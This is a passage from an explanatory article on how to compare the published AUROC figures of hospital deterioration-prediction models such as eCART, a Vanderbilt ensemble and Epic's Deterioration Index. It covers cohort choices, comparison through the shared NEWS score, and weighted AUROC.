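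According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the work of producing them discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already deal with the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

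The commenters have the better argument about comparing models, since a hospital makes this comparison before it buys, not at the bedside. But the cards are not enough for a fair comparison. The 31 items that Nonalgorithmic lists cover the patients, data and validation, but not prediction times or whether the AUROC is calculated per stay or per score. A hospital could ask for all of this information in its purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for the 31 items in the contract, and again whenever the vendor updates the model.

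In reply to the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson quoted by Vaidya said the company already advises its customers to validate models locally. The spokesperson added that most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested first-generation models.

### Two papers, choice by choice

The five choices behind every figure are also a checklist for comparing two papers. The table compares the eCART study by Churpek and colleagues with the Vanderbilt study by Arvelo and colleagues on each choice.

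| Choice | Churpek and colleagues (2025) | Arvelo and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients? | Adults with a ward stay at 21 hospitals in three health systems, 2009–2023 | Adults on wards at one hospital, after June 2020. No stays under a day, palliative care or direct admissions to intensive care. At least one page within the horizon |
| Which prediction times? | Whenever a new observation reached the record | From 24 hours after admission, whenever a new page arrived |
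| Which outcome? | Death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | Rapid response call, unplanned transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest within 24 hours, confirmed by chart review |
| Which data counted as available? | 97 inputs from stored records | Epic's latest score, and pages except those in the three hours before an event |
| What is scored? | Every score, about 133 million in all | One random score per stay, repeated 100 times |
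| **AUROC of the new model** | 0.834 | 0.767 |
| **AUROC of the comparison score** | NEWS, 0.766 | Epic Deterioration Index, 0.752 |

The AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.767 don't show which model is better, because the two papers share only a 24-hour prediction horizon and part of the outcome definition. The differences between the papers don't all favour the same model.

The rapid response calls put the Vanderbilt ensemble at a disadvantage because they were the hardest events to predict. The choice of patients may have helped it. About 13% of events at Vanderbilt had no page in the preceding 24 hours, and a test that requires a page leaves out patients for whom the ensemble would have had no new text to process. The three-hour rule makes prediction harder for the ensemble by removing the most alarming messages. Live software couldn't apply this rule because it depends on knowing when the event will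 occur.

Counting every score probably lowered the eCART figure. NEWS is a fixed public formula, but its AUROC was 0.766 in this study and 0.829 at Yale. Its PPV at a score of 5 was 5.4% in this study and 9.5% at Yale, with almost the same sensitivity. Edelson and colleagues attribute the lower AUROCs in some earlier studies to counting every score instead of drawing one per stay. This difference in method could also explain much of the gap here, although the hospitals and years differed too.

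### Comparing models through a shared score

Two models that have not been tested on the same patients can sometimes be compared through a third score. AgileMD's *How to Vet Early Warning Scores* suggests comparing each model with the same public score. If model A outperforms the public score by more than model B does, A is probably better, provided that the public score behaves similarly in both datasets.

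Comparing models by their lead over a shared baseline, such as NEWS, works better than comparing raw AUROCs because the lead varies less than the AUROCs themselves. eCART's AUROC was 0.895 at Yale and 0.834 in the 21-hospital study, a gap of 0.061, but its lead over NEWS was 0.066 at Yale and 0.068 in the larger study. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the 21 hospitals included some in Connecticut and Rhode Island and probably overlapped with Yale's. Among the seven Yale hospitals, the lead ranged from 0.054 to 0.085, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two indirect comparisons means little.

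Epic's index provides a link between eCART and the Vanderbilt ensemble. At Yale, eCART beat it by 0.087. At Vanderbilt, the ensemble beat it by 0.015 with the same 24-hour horizon. If both leads carried over to other hospitals, eCART would be ahead of the ensemble by

0.087 − 0.015 = 0.072

Epic's index had an AUROC of 0.808 at Yale and 0.752 at Vanderbilt, so AgileMD's condition isn't met. The outcome definition also differed, and eCART's developers didn't train it to predict rapid response calls. The calculation makes it likely that eCART predicts transfers and ward deaths better than Epic's index does, but it is weak evidence about the full Vanderbilt outcome.

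### Analyses that would make the figures comparable

Both teams could make their results much easier to compare without exchanging any patient data.

- **Add NEWS at Vanderbilt.** The formula is public and needs only vital signs, so Arvelo and colleagues could calculate it for the same patients and moments. This would give a direct link to the 21-hospital study.
- **Use a common outcome.** The Vanderbilt team could drop the rapid response calls and add ward deaths. The change in the ensemble's lead over Epic's index would matter more than the change in its AUROC.
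- **Score the stays in the same way.** Churpek and colleagues could draw one random score per stay, starting 24 hours after admission.
- **Delay the inputs.** Both teams could rerun their models with each input available an hour later. A large drop would suggest that the result depends on exact timestamps, which may not be reliable at another hospital.

Differences in case mix need another method. A researcher can give each patient a weight so that one cohort has the same mix of ages or risks as the other. With weights uᵢ for patients who had the outcome and vⱼ for those who did not,

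weighted AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢvⱼcᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢvⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the invented three-group hospital, giving the patients at 1% risk a weight of zero lowers the AUROC from 0.848 to 0.695, the figure expected at a hospital that admits no such patients. The reverse is impossible, because the second hospital has no patients at 1% risk to weight up. Weighting can therefore make two cohorts comparable only for the kinds of patient that both contain.

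If eCART still performed best in each of these analyses, a hospital could reasonably rank it first. If the ranking changed with the outcome definition, the hospital would have to decide whether to predict rapid response calls as well as transfers and deaths.
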